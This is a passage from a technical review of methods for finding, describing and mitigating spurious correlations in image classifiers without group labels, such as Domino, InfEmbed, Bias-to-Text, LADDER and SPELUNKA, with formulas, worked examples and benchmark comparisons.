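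XRM's main assumption is that the spurious feature is easier to learn than the real one. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this with two coloured-digit tasks whose training data were statistically identical, with shape predicting the label 75% of the time and colour 85%. When shape was the intended feature, XRM with group DRO reached 71% test accuracy, compared with 37% for standard training. When colour was the intended feature, XRM with group DRO reached 57% and standard training 85%. The training data don't show which feature is intended, so choosing XRM involves a judgement about which one is spurious.

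### Loss histories and predicted cues

Targeted augmentations for bias mitigation (TAB), the method of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, has no settings of its own to tune. It trains a helper model until it fits the training data and records each example's loss after every epoch. Within each label, it splits these loss histories into two clusters, repeats examples from the smaller cluster until both are the same size, and trains a new model on the result.

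On Waterbirds, the smaller clusters contained only 41% of the exceptions, but repeating the examples in those clusters raised the exceptions' share of the training data from 5% to 66%. On a task with 200 bird species and no known correlation to correct, TAB's average accuracy was only slightly below that of standard training (73.0% compared with 74.8%) and above JTT's 69.9%. TAB relies on the exceptions being a minority within each label and on their losses falling more slowly than those of other examples. With only two clusters per label, it also cannot separate different kinds of exception from one another.

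*Fine-Grained Class-Conditional Distribution Balancing for Debiased Learning* (Zhao and Zhang, 2026) introduces FG-CCDB. The method first trains a model on a random 10% of the data. For each label, it keeps the half of the examples on which this model is most confident, which should include few exceptions to the spurious correlation, and trains a more biased model on them. After three rounds of this selection, it uses the last model's answer for each example as the predicted spurious cue.

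FG-CCDB then counts the examples in each cell, meaning each combination of predicted cue i and true label j. An example's weight is

qᵢ / (Pᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ),

where Mᵢⱼ is the number of examples in the cell, Pᵢⱼ is the share of label j's examples that have cue i, and qᵢ is the share of all examples that have it. Weights of qᵢ / Mᵢⱼ would already make the cue useless for predicting the label, and the extra division by Pᵢⱼ favours the rare cells further. If the cells matched the true Waterbirds groups, a waterbird on land would weigh about 1,100 times as much as a landbird on land, and about 95% of the images drawn for the final model would be exceptions. Zhao and Zhang defend the strong weighting on the grounds that the common cells are more varied, so equalising the cells is not enough.

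*Fine-Grained Bias Exploration and Mitigation for Group-Robust Classification* (Zhao, Zhang and Li, 2025), an earlier version of the work, states the assumption behind the cells, which is that each label is correlated with one abstract attribute, possibly a mixture of several, and that there are as many attribute values as labels. A mixture can be enough in practice. On a car dataset with two spurious features, accuracy fell by 4.9 points when both features were unusual, compared with 69.2 points for standard training. Zhao and Zhang warn that the predicted cue may be less reliable when only one group is rare, as in CelebA.

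### How far the results can be compared

The next table gives worst-group accuracy for the four methods that are described as needing no group labels, along with the baselines from the same papers.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Standard training (Waterbirds, CelebA) | Group DRO with true labels (Waterbirds, CelebA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| uLA | 86.1% | 86.5% | 72.6%, 47.2% | 91.4%, 88.9% |
| XRM with group DRO | 88.1% | 89.1% | 66.4%, 54.3% | 86.5%, 88.3% |
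| TAB | 55.9% | 40.0% | 44.9%, 34.8% | 68.5%, 85.7% |
| FG-CCDB | 90.6% | 89.2% | 72.6%, 47.2% | 91.4%, 88.9% |

TAB's scores are low partly because its test used a smaller network and only 15% of the CelebA training data. Even so, TAB closed less than half of the gap to group DRO on Waterbirds and about a tenth of the gap on CelebA.

Some group information also enters through the benchmarks. Tsirigotis and colleagues and Zhao and Zhang both list standard training at 72.6% and 47.2% as a baseline without validation labels, but Liu and colleagues obtained these figures by tuning for the worst group. The gain over a baseline that used no labels could therefore be larger than reported.

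The balanced Waterbirds validation set has the opposite effect, making label-free tuning look easier than it is. Zhao and Zhang tune without group labels by selecting the model with the highest accuracy on whichever class it classifies less accurately. Suppose a model recognises 96% of waterbirds on water and 60% of those on land. If half of the waterbirds in the validation set are on land, its waterbird accuracy is 78%, which reveals the problem. If the validation set has the same proportions as the training data, its accuracy is 94%. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues avoided leaking group information in this way by weighting the validation groups to match the training data.

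### Scarce data and group labels from heatmaps

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared repair methods under conditions closer to those in medicine. Data was scarce, and the spurious correlation was very strong and equally so in the training and validation sets. They ran each method that needs group labels twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy).

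SpRAy starts with a heatmap for each image, which shows how much each region contributed to the model's answer. It makes the heatmap by passing the model's output score backwards through the network, dividing it among the neurons in each layer according to their contributions, until every pixel has a share. SpRAy then links similar heatmaps in a graph and clusters them. In a digit task where half of the zeros were red, one cluster contained zeros the model recognised by colour and another contained zeros it recognised by shape. A person has to interpret the clusters, and then every image in a cluster can receive the same attribute label.

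SpRAy could not reliably supply the group information that the repair methods get from true labels. Delzer and Bender found that it struggled with complex features and very small groups, so most of the methods remained hard to use without manual annotation. The most consistent method in their comparison, counterfactual knowledge distillation, needs no group labels. It alters images until the model changes its prediction, and a teacher (a human expert or an unbiased model) then judges whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, the method adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. The teacher must know the correct label but does not have to suspect a particular attribute beforehand.

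Delzer and Bender also found that model selection was unreliable because the validation sets contained so few exceptions. True group labels do not solve this problem. Suppose one model gets 80% of the exceptions right in the long run and another gets 60%. On a validation set with five exceptions, if the two models' errors are independent, the worse model will equal or beat the better one about 36% of the time.

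### Which methods are free of group labels?

CVaR DRO, JTT and Learning from Failure train without group labels but use them for tuning. uLA, XRM, TAB and FG-CCDB need no group labels for training or tuning, although the balanced Waterbirds validation set may have helped some of them. With SpRAy, a person interprets clusters instead of labelling groups by hand, and the methods that use the resulting labels still need enough exceptions to the spurious correlation for tuning.

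All of these methods still make assumptions about the groups. They rely on a biased model learning the spurious feature first, and all but uLA also need training examples that break the spurious correlation.

Pezeshki and colleagues applied XRM to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs without group labels. XRM separated planes in blue skies and deer in green landscapes from less typical pictures of planes and deer, but the researchers still had to look at the pictures to identify background colour as the difference.

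## How does slice discovery find groups of related failures?

Slice discovery searches for slices of a dataset on which a trained classifier does unusually badly. A slice is a subset whose members share a property that a person could describe, such as "waterbirds on land". The method aims to identify the classifier's failures rather than repair them.

Much of the motivation comes from medicine. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a problem called hidden stratification, in which one label covers several clinically different kinds of case and nobody has recorded which case is which. Its main example is a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on the X-ray, and 80% of the collapsed lungs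 in the test set already had one. The model's AUC, the probability that it scores a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it, was 0.87 overall. It was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain but only 0.77 for those without, even though the untreated patients are the ones in danger.

A radiologist found this flaw by looking through the model's mistakes and noticing that many of the missed cases had no drain. To see whether an algorithm could help, the researchers clustered the model's embeddings of the collapsed-lung X-rays and compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the first cluster and 84% of the second, a difference that a doctor could easily spot. The same procedure failed on X-rays of bones and joints. The model for those X-rays did badly on degenerative joint disease, but the disease made up 12% of the high-error cluster and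 8% of the low-error one.

Hidden stratification is still a problem in medical imaging. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically relevant failures do not always match the information developers have recorded.

### The slice discovery problem

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *DOMINO*, define the task formally. The inputs are a trained classifier and a set of labelled examples (xᵢ, yᵢ). The output is a list of slicing functions ψ₁, ψ₂ and so on. Each function takes an example and its label and returns 1 if the example belongs to the slice and 0 if it doesn't. The model underperforms on a true slice S if its accuracy inside S is lower than its accuracy outside by more than a chosen margin ε. The search succeeds if, for every such S, at least one of the functions satisfies

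P(x is in S | ψ(x, y) = 1) > β,

where β is a chosen threshold. With β = 0.8, more than 80% of the X-rays that one function selects would have to be, for example, collapsed lungs without drains.

A useful slice must have a high error rate and be coherent, meaning that its members share something an expert would recognise. Either requirement is easy to meet alone. The set of all the model's mistakes has an error rate of 100% but may have no common theme. "X-rays of children" is a coherent slice, but the model may make few errors on it.

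### How Domino works

Domino, the method of Eyuboglu and colleagues, has three steps: embed, slice and describe.

The first step turns every input into an embedding, using a model that places inputs and text in the same space. For photographs, the model is CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs. Images lie close to text that describes them, such as pictures of forests to "a photo of a forest". Eyuboglu and colleagues expected these embeddings to group images by properties that people have words for.

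The second step fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of several slices. Each slice has a bell-shaped distribution of embeddings, a probability for each true label and a probability for each answer the classifier might give. Fitting the model means choosing all of these to maximise

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ,

where Sⱼ is slice j, zᵢ is the embedding of example i, yᵢ is its true label and ŷᵢ is the classifier's answer. The weight γ controls how much labels and answers count compared with appearance.

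Suppose the classifier calls a gull in a forest a landbird. Slice A contains mostly landbirds in forests that the classifier gets right, and slice B contains waterbirds that it calls landbirds. The slices are equally large, and the other probabilities are as follows:

| | Slice A | Slice B |
|---|---|---|
| Relative probability of the gull's embedding | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Probability of the true label "waterbird" | 0.05 | 0.9 |
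| Probability of the answer "landbird" | 0.95 | 0.9 |

With γ = 0, only appearance counts, and the gull belongs to slice A with probability 80%. With γ = 1, the products are 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.038 for A and 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.162 for B, so it belongs to B with probability 81%. Eyuboglu and colleagues use γ = 10, which gives errors even more weight. They advise lowering γ if the slices look incoherent and raising it if the classifier does not perform poorly on them. Domino fits 25 slices and returns the ones where the classifier's answers differ most from the true labels.

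In the third step, Domino picks a phrase to describe each slice. It averages the embeddings in the slice, subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class, and picks the candidate phrase whose embedding has the largest dot product with the result. The subtraction removes what the class has in common. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, one for "bird" and one for "forest". If the slice average were (0.9, 0.8) and the class average were (0.9, 0.1), the difference would be (0, 0.7), and Domino would pick "forest". Without the subtraction, it would pick "bird". For one set of photographs, the candidates were "a photo of" followed by each of the 10,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia. Later methods use captions of the images instead of a fixed list.

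### How often Domino finds the slice

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings. Each one consists of a dataset, a model trained on it and at least one known slice on which the model underperforms. Of these, 984 use photographs, 221 use chest X-rays and 30 use recordings of brain activity (EEG). The slices are of three kinds:

- Rare slices (202 settings) are subclasses that make up between 1% and 10% of their class.
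- Correlation slices (706 settings) contain the exceptions to a correlation between the label and another attribute, with a correlation coefficient between 0.2 and 0.8.
- Noisy-label slices (327 settings) are subclasses in which between 1% and 30% of the labels are wrong.

The score is precision-at-10, the share of the ten highest-ranked examples in a discovered slice that belong to the true slice. Domino identified only 36% of the slices, though that was 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. It named the slice exactly in 35% of settings. For correlation slices in photographs, the right name or a synonym ranked first 41% of the time and in the top ten phrases 55% of the time. These naming results are good for a choice among thousands of phrases.

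A much simpler method beat Domino's mixture model on correlation slices. The simpler method groups examples by true label and predicted label and treats each group as a slice, which gives four slices in a two-label task. Eyuboglu and colleagues conclude that inspecting these slices may be enough when a correlation is strong. For example, if a classifier relies on the background, many of the waterbirds it misclassifies as landbirds will be on land.

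The simple method probably works less well when exceptions are scarce. If the label and the attribute are both evenly split, a correlation of 0.2 makes 40% of the examples exceptions, and one of 0.8 still leaves 10%. In the Waterbirds training data, the figure is only 5%. Suppose a classifier gets 4% of waterbirds on water wrong and 40% of those on land. The share of exceptions in the cell "waterbirds called landbirds" then depends heavily on how common they are:

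| Waterbirds on land | Mistakes per 1,000 waterbirds (on water, on land) | Share of the cell on land |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 24, 160 | 87% |
| 10% | 36, 40 | 53% |
| 5% | 38, 20 | 34% |

In the last case, someone looking through the cell would see mostly birds on water. A method that also compares the images could still separate the two kinds of mistake.

### PlaneSpot

Later methods differ mainly in what they treat as similar. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduces PlaneSpot, which treats two images as similar if the classifier represents them alike and is about equally confident in the correct label for each. PlaneSpot reduces the classifier's embedding of each image to a point on a two-dimensional map and adds the confidence as a third coordinate. It then clusters the points and ranks the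 clusters by error rate multiplied by number of errors.

Plumb and colleagues also built a stricter test, because a method can have high precision while finding only a small part of a slice, such as "zebras with people" when the model fails on all zebras. In addition, no one can count false alarms without knowing every real failure. They generated simple pictures of squares, circles and other shapes, and trained classifiers to detect squares. They mislabeled training pictures that had chosen combinations of features, which gave each model one to three known "blindspots". A method counts as finding a blindspot if its groups with at least 80% of their pictures inside the blindspot together cover at least 80% of it.

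PlaneSpot found 88% of the blindspots, compared with 64% for Domino and 79% for Spotlight, an earlier method that looks for high-loss regions of an embedding. Only 2% of PlaneSpot's groups were false discoveries. On real photographs, even with both thresholds lowered to 50%, PlaneSpot found only 48% of the blindspots, Domino 38% and Spotlight 14%. Every method also found a smaller share of the blindspots when a model had more of them, often because the method merged several into one group.

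The test has limited relevance to spurious correlations for two reasons. Its blindspots came from wrong labels, and Plumb and colleagues say it is an open question whether such blindspots resemble natural ones. They also tuned each method on 20 other models with known blindspots, which someone searching for an unknown flaw doesn't have.

Plumb and colleagues also warn that the groups a method returns can misrepresent a model's accuracy. If a model gets 90% of pictures of zebras with people right, a method that returns only the 10% it gets wrong would make the model seem to fail on all of them. The accuracy has to be measured on a fresh sample of pictures that fit the description. A later user study of Domino and PlaneSpot examined whether people can write a correct description from such groups.

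### InfEmbed

Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, argue that the mistakes in a slice should be "wrong for the same reason". They look for that reason in the training data. The influence of a training example on a test example is an estimate of how much the loss on the test example would change if the model were retrained without the training example. The formula is

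influence(z′, z) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where z′ is the training example, z is the test example, ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters and H describes how the loss curves around their current values. InfEmbed, their method, gives each example a short list of numbers such that the dot product of two lists approximates this influence. It then clusters the test examples by their lists, so test examples that depend on the training data in similar ways end up together.

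A simplified case shows what this similarity measures. If only the model's last layer counts and the curvature term drops out, two examples are similar when

(y − p)ᵀ(y′ − p′) · xᵀx′

is large. Here x is an example's embedding in the last layer, y is a vector with 1 for the true label and 0 for the others, and p contains the model's probabilities. Take two waterbirds on land that the model calls landbirds with 90% confidence. For both, y − p = (0.9, −0.9), and the first factor is 1.62. If the model had instead recognised the second bird with 95% confidence, the factor would be only 0.09. For a landbird on water that the model calls a waterbird with 90% confidence, it would be −1.62. InfEmbed would therefore tend to put the two kinds of exception in separate slices, even though reliance on the background causes both kinds of mistake.

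Grouping by influence can also bring together images that look unrelated. In ImageNet, a large photograph collection, InfEmbed put vine snakes and analogue clocks in the same slice. The training images with the most harmful influence on that slice all contained a clock hand, which looks a little like a snake.

Wang and colleagues also planted a spurious correlation. They trained a model to sort hand X-rays into five age groups after adding a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training image from the mid-puberty group, but to none of the test images. For all three marks, the worst slice that InfEmbed found consisted of mid-puberty X-rays, and about 80% of the training images with the most harmful influence on it carried the mark. Seeing those training images brings a user much closer to the cause than a list of mistakes would. But because every mid-puberty training image was marked, the result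 does not separate the mark's influence from the age group's. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that users still have to work out which feature caused the errors.

### Manifold compactness

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, measure coherence by whether the members of a slice are close neighbours. They link every image to its ten nearest neighbours in an embedding such as CLIP's. The manifold compactness of a slice S is

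MC(S) = (1/|S|) Σ qᵢⱼ,

where the sum runs over pairs in the slice and qᵢⱼ is 1 if image j is one of the ten nearest neighbours of image i, and 0 otherwise. A compactness of 8 means that, on average, eight of an image's ten neighbours are in the slice too. The measure needs no slice labels.

Their algorithm, MCSD, gives each image a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximises

Σ wᵢℓᵢ + λ Σ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ,

where ℓᵢ is the model's loss on image i. A limit on the total weight keeps the slice small. The first term favours errors and the second favours neighbours. On blond people in CelebA, where the classifier's overall accuracy was 76.4%, a search by loss alone (λ = 0) gave a slice with 27.8% accuracy and a compactness of 2.9. With λ = 2, accuracy in the slice was 33.8% and compactness 8.1. All the sampled images from the second slice showed men, which matches the known correlation between blond hair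 and women. MCSD had found it without gender labels.

Yu and colleagues also used the slice to improve the model. They added blond men from the validation set to the training data, using the existing gender labels to select them. Worst-group accuracy rose from 37.8% to 59.8%, while adding the same number of random images raised it to only 42.4%.

The next table gives precision-at-10 from two comparisons on Domino's benchmark, one by Wang and colleagues on its photographs and one by Yu and colleagues on 886 publicly available settings.

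| Comparison | Method | Rare | Correlation | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Domino | 40% | 45% | 60% |
| Wang and colleagues | InfEmbed | 65% | 55% | 67% |
| Yu and colleagues | Spotlight | 28.7% | 32.3% | 43.2% |
| Yu and colleagues | PlaneSpot | 18.1% | 26.1% | 29.4% |
| Yu and colleagues | Domino | 52.5% | 36.2% | 51.7% |
| Yu and colleagues | MCSD | 61.1% | 47.4% | 60.6% |

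InfEmbed and MCSD both improve on Domino, but both do worst on correlation slices. On those slices, simply grouping examples by true and predicted label had already beaten Domino's mixture model. Neither comparison with Domino includes this simpler method, so it is unclear whether InfEmbed and MCSD are better than it.

The rankings also depend on the test. PlaneSpot did best on the synthetic images from the paper that introduced it and worst here. When Wang and colleagues repeated the synthetic test, InfEmbed found 91% of the blindspots and PlaneSpot 85%, but 15% of InfEmbed's groups were false discoveries, compared with 7% of PlaneSpot's. Precision alone would not show that InfEmbed found more of the blindspots. *GH-ESD* (2025), which extends slice discovery to individual objects within images, explains that most studies still report precision because predicted and true slices can split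 or merge, so recall depends on how they are matched.

Another method, *CB-SLICE* (2026), describes failures using a model that first predicts named concepts and then derives the label from them. The paper reports that the method finds both known and new failures, but also that results may be worse if the list of concepts is noisy or incomplete. This is a serious limitation when nobody suspects the spurious attribute, because the list may not include it.

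### What slice discovery needs

Slice discovery needs correct labels, because it counts any disagreement with a label as a mistake. In a collection of news articles, InfEmbed found a slice of 139 articles on which the model's accuracy was only 3%. Most were labelled "science/technology", but the model had classified them as "business". They were about technology companies, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the labels were wrong. Wrong labels would be harder to notice if the model agreed with them. If the people who labelled photographs had themselves used snow to tell wolves from huskies, a model that did the same would appear to make no mistakes.

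Slice discovery also needs exceptions in data that the model did not train on, since a network can fit nearly all of its training examples. Wang and colleagues call it a major limitation that this held-out data must include the kind of error one is looking for. In a held-out set of 1,000 images with the same proportions as the Waterbirds training data, about 12 would show a waterbird on land. A classifier with 60% accuracy on that group would get about five of them wrong, which leaves very few errors for a clustering method to group. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a person who checks whether selected examples belong to a suspected slice. This could make better use of a few exceptions, but the held-out data must still contain them.

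Finally, the embedding has to represent the feature that the failures share. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that a classifier's own embedding may not, because training encourages a network to ignore nuisance variables. A slight change in how a scanner records an image might therefore lower accuracy without forming a visible cluster. The problem is smaller for spurious correlations, because a classifier that relies on a feature has to represent it somehow. Consistent with this, Eyuboglu and colleagues found that CLIP's large advantage over the classifier's own embedding shrank on correlation slices.

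An outside embedding can also miss features. CLIP is likely to represent X-rays poorly, so Eyuboglu and colleagues trained other models on pairs of X-rays and radiologists' reports. They assume that the reports mention possible correlates of the label, such as attributes of the patient. If radiologists never write about a hospital tag, such an embedding might barely represent it. In tests by Plumb and colleagues, all four methods were less likely to find a blindspot if its definition included the position of the square in the picture.

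## How are the failures put into words?

Slice discovery usually ends with a set of images, and someone still has to work out what they have in common. A description such as "waterbirds in forests" saves that work. An engineer can also search new data for images that match the description and measure the model's accuracy on them. If the accuracy is normal, the description was wrong or incomplete.

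Domino chooses its descriptions from a list of candidate phrases. Several later methods take their words from captions, written reports or a language model's answers, so nobody has to think of the right phrase beforehand.

### Keywords from captions

Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, introduce Bias-to-Text, which examines one class at a time:

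1. Run the classifier on labelled validation images and collect the images of the class that it gets wrong.
2. Generate a caption for each of these images with a captioning model.
3. Extract up to 20 common keywords from the captions, each at most three words long.
4. Score each keyword by how much better it fits the wrong images than the right ones.

The score of a keyword a is

s(a) = sim(a, wrong) − sim(a, right),

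where sim is the average cosine similarity between CLIP's embedding of the keyword and its embeddings of the images. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction.

Suppose a classifier gets three waterbirds wrong and four right, and the captions of the three wrong images often contain "bird" and "forest". The numbers are invented.

| Keyword | Similarity to the wrong images | Average | Similarity to the right images | Average | Score |
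|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| forest | 0.26, 0.25, 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.19, 0.20, 0.24, 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| bird | 0.27, 0.25, 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.27, 0.26, 0.28, 0.27 | 0.27 | −0.01 |

"Bird" fits both sets about equally well, so its score is close to zero. "Forest" fits the misclassified images better, which suggests that the classifier has trouble with waterbirds in forests. The keyword describes only the exception, so the user has to infer that the classifier associates waterbirds with water. The published scores seem to be multiplied by 100, which would make these two 4 and −1.

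The next table shows some of the keywords that Kim and colleagues found. The last three rows come from ImageNet and Dollar Street, a collection of household objects from countries with different incomes.

| True class | Keyword | Score | Accuracy on images with the keyword | Accuracy on the whole class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond | man | 1.22 | 38.2% | 86.0% |
| Landbird | ocean | 3.41 | 44.4% | 89.9% |
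| Landbird | bird | −1.64 | 93.8% | 89.9% |
| Wardrobe | cave | 1.83 | 0.0% | 60.7% |
| Ant | flower | 1.03 | 20.9% | 30.0% |
| Horizontal bar | playground | 5.09 | 9.5% | 70.8% |

The classifier tended to mistake ants on flowers for bees, and horizontal bars in playgrounds for swings. Keywords can also reveal wrong labels. For example, "bee" was a keyword for the class "fly" because some images labelled "fly" showed bees.

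Kim and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between the scores of the waterbird keywords and a measure of the classifier's accuracy on matching images. This is weaker support than it seems, because they calculate that measure from how well CLIP similarity separates misclassified images from correctly classified ones, which is nearly what the score measures. The accuracies in the table are a more direct check.

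The keywords also worked as group names. CLIP compared each training image with phrases such as "a photo of a bird in a forest", and the closest phrase determined the image's group. With these groups, group DRO reached 90.7% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 90.4% on CelebA, slightly higher than the 89.9% and 90.0% it reached with the true labels. But Kim and colleagues chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, and measuring that normally requires group labels.

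The balanced Waterbirds validation set probably made the keywords easier to find. If only 5% of the waterbirds were on land, as in the training data, most captions of misclassified images could describe birds on water, and "forest" might not become a keyword. If "forest" did become one, its score would still be positive, because the score compares misclassified images with correctly classified ones.

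### Training a more biased model first

A classifier that has memorised the exceptions makes few mistakes to describe. *FACTS* ("First Amplify Correlations and Then Slice") therefore starts by training a model that relies more heavily on the spurious correlation. Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues strongly penalise large parameters so that the model can learn only a simple rule. They try several penalty strengths and keep the one for which the probability of the correct label varies most within each class. A large variation suggests that the model is confident on ordinary images and wrong on exceptions.

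FACTS then fits a mixture model to each class, much as Domino does for the whole dataset. It maximises

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(bᵢ | Sⱼ)^α,

where Sⱼ is slice j, zᵢ is the CLIP embedding of image i, bᵢ is the list of scores the biased model gives to all the labels, and α controls how much those scores count. The user sees the slices with the lowest accuracy first. Yenamandra and colleagues named them with the keyword procedure from Bias-to-Text.

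FACTS and Domino had the same precision-at-10 on Waterbirds (100%) and CelebA (90%). They differed on NICO++, a set of photographs with six classes and six contexts, such as grass or water. Yenamandra and colleagues linked each class to one context, which left five kinds of exception per class. When 95% of the images in each context belonged to the linked class, FACTS reached 62% and Domino 27%. For birds, which usually appeared on grass, FACTS found slices named "water", "sunset" and "trees", with accuracies of 21%, 22% and 33%, compared with 100% on the slice named "grass".

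Most of this gain came from the biased model. Precision was 58% with its scores alone, 38% with CLIP embeddings alone, and 62% with both. But FACTS deliberately makes this model worse before searching with it, so the slices it finds show which correlations are in the data and easy for a network to learn. They don't prove that the model in actual use relies on them. Yenamandra and colleagues also assume that no image has more than one spurious attribute.

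### From sentences to hypotheses

Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, start from a classifier after ordinary training and ask what its correct answers have in common. LADDER examines each class in five steps:

1. Learn a linear map from the classifier's embeddings to those of a vision-language model such as CLIP.
2. Average the mapped embeddings of the correctly classified images and subtract the average for the misclassified ones.
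3. Retrieve the 100 or 200 sentences that lie closest to this difference, from a collection of captions or medical reports.
4. Give the sentences to a language model, which proposes attributes that the classifier may rely on and writes five test sentences for each.
5. Compare the images with the test sentences, and report an attribute if the error rate on images without it is at least 10% above that of the class.

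For waterbirds, the retrieved sentences mentioned oceans, boats and docks. LADDER therefore names the feature that helps the classifier, while Bias-to-Text names the exception. The language model receives no images, and its instructions omit the name of the dataset and words such as "water" or "tube" that would reveal the answer.

LADDER also found the flaw that a radiologist had discovered by hand in the collapsed-lung model. The retrieved sentences mentioned chest tubes, and LADDER estimated the classifier's accuracy at about 98% for patients with a tube and 31% for those without. The 31% may exaggerate the problem, since Ghosh and colleagues' repair results give the standard model's performance on patients without tubes as 60.3%. The figures may differ because LADDER uses the classifier's own embedding to determine whether a tube is present, and that embedding probably represents tubes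 less clearly in the images the classifier gets wrong.

The same doubt applies to unexpected attributes. LADDER reports 97.3% accuracy on flying waterbirds and 68.6% on other waterbirds. The gap could reflect a real weakness, or "flying" could lie close to "ocean" and "sky" in the embedding.

Full sentences can express relations that keywords lose. In an artificial dataset where one class always had a yellow box to the left of a red one, LADDER identified the position of the boxes as the problem. LADDER can also use records instead of captions. From a list of facts about each mammogram, the language model proposed age and an image-format setting as possible sources of error. Accuracy differed by 19.5% between patients over 70 and the rest, and by 10% between the two formats.

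### Proposals tested without labelled images

All three methods need correctly labeled images, which someone who downloads a finished classifier may not have. In *CLASSIFIER-TO-BIAS* (2025), Guimard, D'Incà and colleagues present a method, C2B, that needs only a task description and the class names. They ask a language model which attributes might affect accuracy on each class. For birdhouses, the model proposed the shape (rectangular, cylindrical or spherical) and the surroundings (in a garden, near a door or near a window).

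The language model then writes a caption for each combination, such as "a photo of a spherical birdhouse". A retrieval system fetches the best-matching images from a large database, and the caption serves as their label. C2B runs the classifier on these images and gives each value of an attribute the score

φⱼ = Aⱼ − average of Aₖ over the other values,

where Aⱼ is the accuracy on images with value j. With invented accuracies of 90% for rectangular birdhouses, 60% for cylindrical ones and 45% for spherical ones, the scores are 0.375, −0.075 and −0.30. The classifier does worst on spherical birdhouses.

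Guimard and colleagues tested C2B on a face-attribute model using CelebA, and on four ImageNet classifiers using ImageNet-X, which adds annotations to ImageNet. They report that C2B found biases in both datasets that had not been annotated, and that it did better than Bias-to-Text, which had the correct labels. C2B can find these extra biases because its language model proposes attributes for each class separately, such as tail colour for birds or horn size for deer, while annotators usually apply one list to the whole dataset.

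A low score can have causes other than a spurious correlation. Spherical birdhouses may be rare in the training data, or the retrieval system may have returned images of lamps instead. Guimard and colleagues acknowledge that the reliability of the scores depends on how accurate the retrieval is.

### Unexpected associations in search results

Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, look for associations where there is no classification task and so no mistakes to collect. SPELUNKA examines vision-language models that rank images by how well they match a text query. A captioning model first describes every image in an unlabelled collection. A language model extracts objects and descriptors of at most two words, and clustering merges synonyms such as "TV" and "television". For each of these elements e, SPELUNKA then calculates

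Δ(e) = share of the top-ranked images that mention e − share of all images that mention e,

where an image "mentions" an element if its caption does. It repeats the calculation on 1,000 random resamples of the data and keeps the differences whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

When Parent and colleagues searched a collection of face photographs for "person", a model called AIMV2 ranked photographs of Asian women unusually high. They were 18.7 percentage points more common in the top results than in the whole collection. In a second collection, the difference was 16.8 points. Of the 15 associations that could be compared across the two collections, 14 had the same direction in both.

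In a test with a known answer, the researchers turned half of a set of television photographs black and white and searched for "expensive". None of the top 20 results was black and white, and SPELUNKA ranked this as the strongest association. When the researchers removed the black-and-white direction from the query's embedding, black-and-white photographs became about as common in the results as in the collection. This is good evidence that the model was using the feature, because the ranking changed when only that part of the query was changed.

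The Waterbirds result is much weaker. Without labels for birds or backgrounds, SPELUNKA extracted "water", "ocean", "trees" and "forest" as frequent elements of the test images. Parent and colleagues present this as recovering the known correlation, but frequent words show only that the captioning model detected the backgrounds. They report no measured link between those words and the type of bird, and captions of almost any outdoor bird photographs would contain similar words.

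The extracted elements did not depend much on the captioning model. With BLIP, LLaVA and Qwen, the elements' frequencies were close to the true ones for types of jewellery and for happy faces, and the directions of the associations broadly agreed. Parent and colleagues still expect the elements to vary with caption quality, and suggest combining the elements from several captioning models.

### Features the captions leave out

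A description can include only what the describer detects and has words for. Kim and colleagues applied ClipCap, their usual captioning model, to chest X-rays and satellite images. It produced nonsense such as "broken nose" for the X-rays and uninformative captions such as "city from the air" for the satellite images. Their solution is to train a specialised captioning model for such data.

Ghosh and colleagues tried replacing the retrieved sentences with descriptions from existing specialised vision-language models. LADDER did about as well with these descriptions on ordinary photographs. On chest X-rays, it did better with radiologists' reports, even though those came from a different collection of patients. The researchers found no suitable model for describing mammograms.

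Some keywords are clues rather than accurate descriptions. The Dollar Street images with the keyword "cave" showed wardrobes in dark rooms in poorer households, and a person had to look at the photographs to find this out. Length limits also matter because a two-word element cannot express that a yellow box is to the left of a red one. SPELUNKA would probably miss that correlation even if every caption mentioned it.

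Yenamandra and colleagues note that a spurious attribute may not match any concept that people recognise. FACTS could still group images that share such an attribute, because its biased model doesn't need a name for it, but the keywords would then describe something else the images happened to have in common. LADDER's use of metadata helps when the metadata contains evidence of the cause, as with the format of the mammograms.

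### Associations the describer already has

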